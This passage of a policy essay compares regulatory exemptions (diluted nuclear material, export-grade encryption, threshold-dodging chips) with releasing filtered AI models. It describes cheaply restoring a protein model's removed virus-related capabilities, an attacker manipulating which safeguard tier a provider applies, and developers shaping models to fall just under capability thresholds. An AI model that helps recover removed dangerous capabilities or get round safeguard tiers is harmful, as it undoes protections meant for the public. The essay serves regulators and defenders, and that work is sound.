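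A regulator could make the test measurable by comparing the effort of recovery with the effort of learning the same thing from scratch. For the protein model, recovery took less than 0.5% of the original training compute. For the small Wikipedia model trained with gradient routing, it took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained. By this measure, the Wikipedia model comes much closer to being irrecoverable. But the amount of text was still small, so the regulator would also need an absolute figure for effort, based on the resources of the attackers it worries about.

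The threshold for how difficult recovery must be would have to be higher for AI than for nuclear material, because a restored model can be copied. Each kilogram of plutonium recovered from waste takes as much work as the last, but a model's capability needs to be restored only once. If restoring it cost $200,000 and a thousand people shared the file, the effective cost would be $200 per person.

The cost of recovery may also fall faster for AI. Extracting plutonium from waste means handling large amounts of radioactive material, and better computers don't change that. Retraining gets cheaper as processors and methods improve, so a derivative that passes one year may fail a few years later. An AI version of paragraph 11 would need a date for repeating the test and someone independent of the developer to carry it out.

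### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let companies sell weaker versions abroad. The aim was to give American companies a foreign market while ensuring that American agencies could still read foreign users' messages.

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and each additional bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. Some export versions used 40-bit keys, which allow 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. A browser and a website use large numbers to agree on a key, and export versions also limited those numbers to 512 bits.

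Websites kept these options long after the rules had stopped requiring them. In 2015, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers into using them. FREAK relied on programming errors in the browsers. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the design of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic:

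1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary, strong connection.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for the export version.
3. The website replies with 512-bit numbers. It signs them, but the signature doesn't cover which version it chose, so the browser takes them for an ordinary reply.
4. The attacker works out the key and can read or alter the traffic.

Most of the work of breaking a connection was a week-long calculation that could be reused for every connection using the same numbers. Each connection then took about a minute to break. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that in April 2015, 8.4% of the million most popular websites with secure connections still supported the export option. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% shared one set of numbers, so one such calculation was enough to compromise about 7% of those sites.

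Neither attack restored a weak product to full strength. A foreign government that wanted strong encryption could build it from published mathematics, so limiting exports to weak versions denied little to a capable adversary. The weak versions mostly harmed ordinary users, including Americans with up-to-date browsers, many years after anyone had a reason to keep them.

American rules now let companies export most mass-market products with strong encryption to most countries without an individual licence. One condition is that users cannot easily change the product's cryptographic functions. An equivalent condition for AI would exclude most models with downloadable weights, because users can fine-tune them.

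Logjam is most relevant to providers that run one model with two sets of safeguards. The provider has to choose which set applies to each request, and an attacker will try to influence that choice to get the fuller version of the model, rather than the weaker version sought in Logjam. OpenAI's earlier Daybreak models, for instance, gave a program that did not specify a tier the highest one available to it. The provider should therefore tie the choice of tier to the user's verified account, so that nothing in the request can change it.

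A deliberately limited security product can also leave its users exposed. If a public code-review tool refuses to look for a certain kind of flaw, that flaw stays in its users' software. However, encryption exists to protect its user, so any weakness harms that person directly, whereas most users lose nothing when a model cannot design a virus. A provider can also retire a hosted model quickly, while nobody could make every website owner remove the export encryption options.

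### Chips designed to fall below a threshold

The American controls of October 2022 identified restricted AI chips partly by processing performance and partly by interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China to stay under the bandwidth limit. This was legal, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as believing that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

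A customer could get around the A800's limits by buying more chips, without modifying them. If slower links had made each chip 20% less effective in training, for example, 25% more chips would have made up for it (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). The actual loss would depend on the model and on how well engineers arranged the work to reduce traffic between chips.

In October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth from the rule's criteria and kept the performance threshold, which DIGITIMES gives as 4,800. It also added a threshold for performance density, meaning performance relative to the chip's area. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that the density threshold was meant to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips instead.

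A chip that scores 6,000 and has an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 7.5. If the manufacturer splits the design into two chips of 400 square millimetres that score 3,000 each, both fall below the score threshold of 4,800. But their density is still 7.5, so a density threshold can catch them.

Export Compliance Daily reports that officials credited the density threshold with bringing the A800 and H800 under the controls. Dropping the bandwidth criterion probably mattered at least as much, since Nvidia had designed the chips to avoid it. According to BIS (2023), the revision took effect on 16 November, about thirteen months after the first controls. It could block further sales but did not recover chips that Chinese customers already had.

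Developers can design models to fit under a threshold in the same way. The European and American compute rules would both regulate a small distilled model lightly, even if it retained the original model's most dangerous capability. AI regulators could borrow from the 2023 changes to the chip rules. BIS now requires notification before exports of certain chips just below the limit, and an AI regulator could likewise ask developers to report models just below its threshold. The regulator could also test how well a derived model performs the dangerous task, regardless of its size, and test products together when customers can easily combine them.

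The regulator would have a harder job than BIS, because anyone with a chip's specifications can calculate its performance and area, while a model's dangerous capability depends on the task, the tools and how hard the testers try. This would make it harder for developers to aim just below a capability threshold, but also harder for honest developers to know whether they had complied.

### The cost of recovery and the alternatives

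An exemption adds danger only if recovering the controlled good from the exempt product is easier than getting it another way. The four cases differ mainly in how much easier or harder recovery was than the alternatives.

| Exempt product | Recovering the controlled thing | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine tablets in 1988 | Cheap | Diverted powder, and later methamphetamine from Mexico |
| Diluted nuclear material | Impracticable, if the IAEA has judged correctly | A reactor and a separation plant |
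| Export-grade encryption | Unnecessary | Published mathematics |
| A800 and H800 | Moderately more chips or engineering | Smuggled chips |

The largest filtered protein model allows a rough version of this comparison. Restoring its virus-related capabilities took 24 exaFLOP of computing and cost at most $79, or about $3.30 per exaFLOP. Training the whole model took about 5,700 exaFLOP, which would cost nearly $19,000 at the same rate. The published derivative therefore saves more than 99% of the computing cost for someone who would otherwise have to train a model from scratch, but nothing for someone who can download an equally good unfiltered model.

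A mistaken exemption is also easier to correct than a mistaken release of model weights. Congress, the DEA and BIS could each end an exemption for future sales, although traffickers had years to exploit the one for tablets first. A developer cannot recall published weights, but it can first offer a new derivative only as a hosted service while outside testers try to recover the missing capability, and release the weights only if recovery proves difficult enough.
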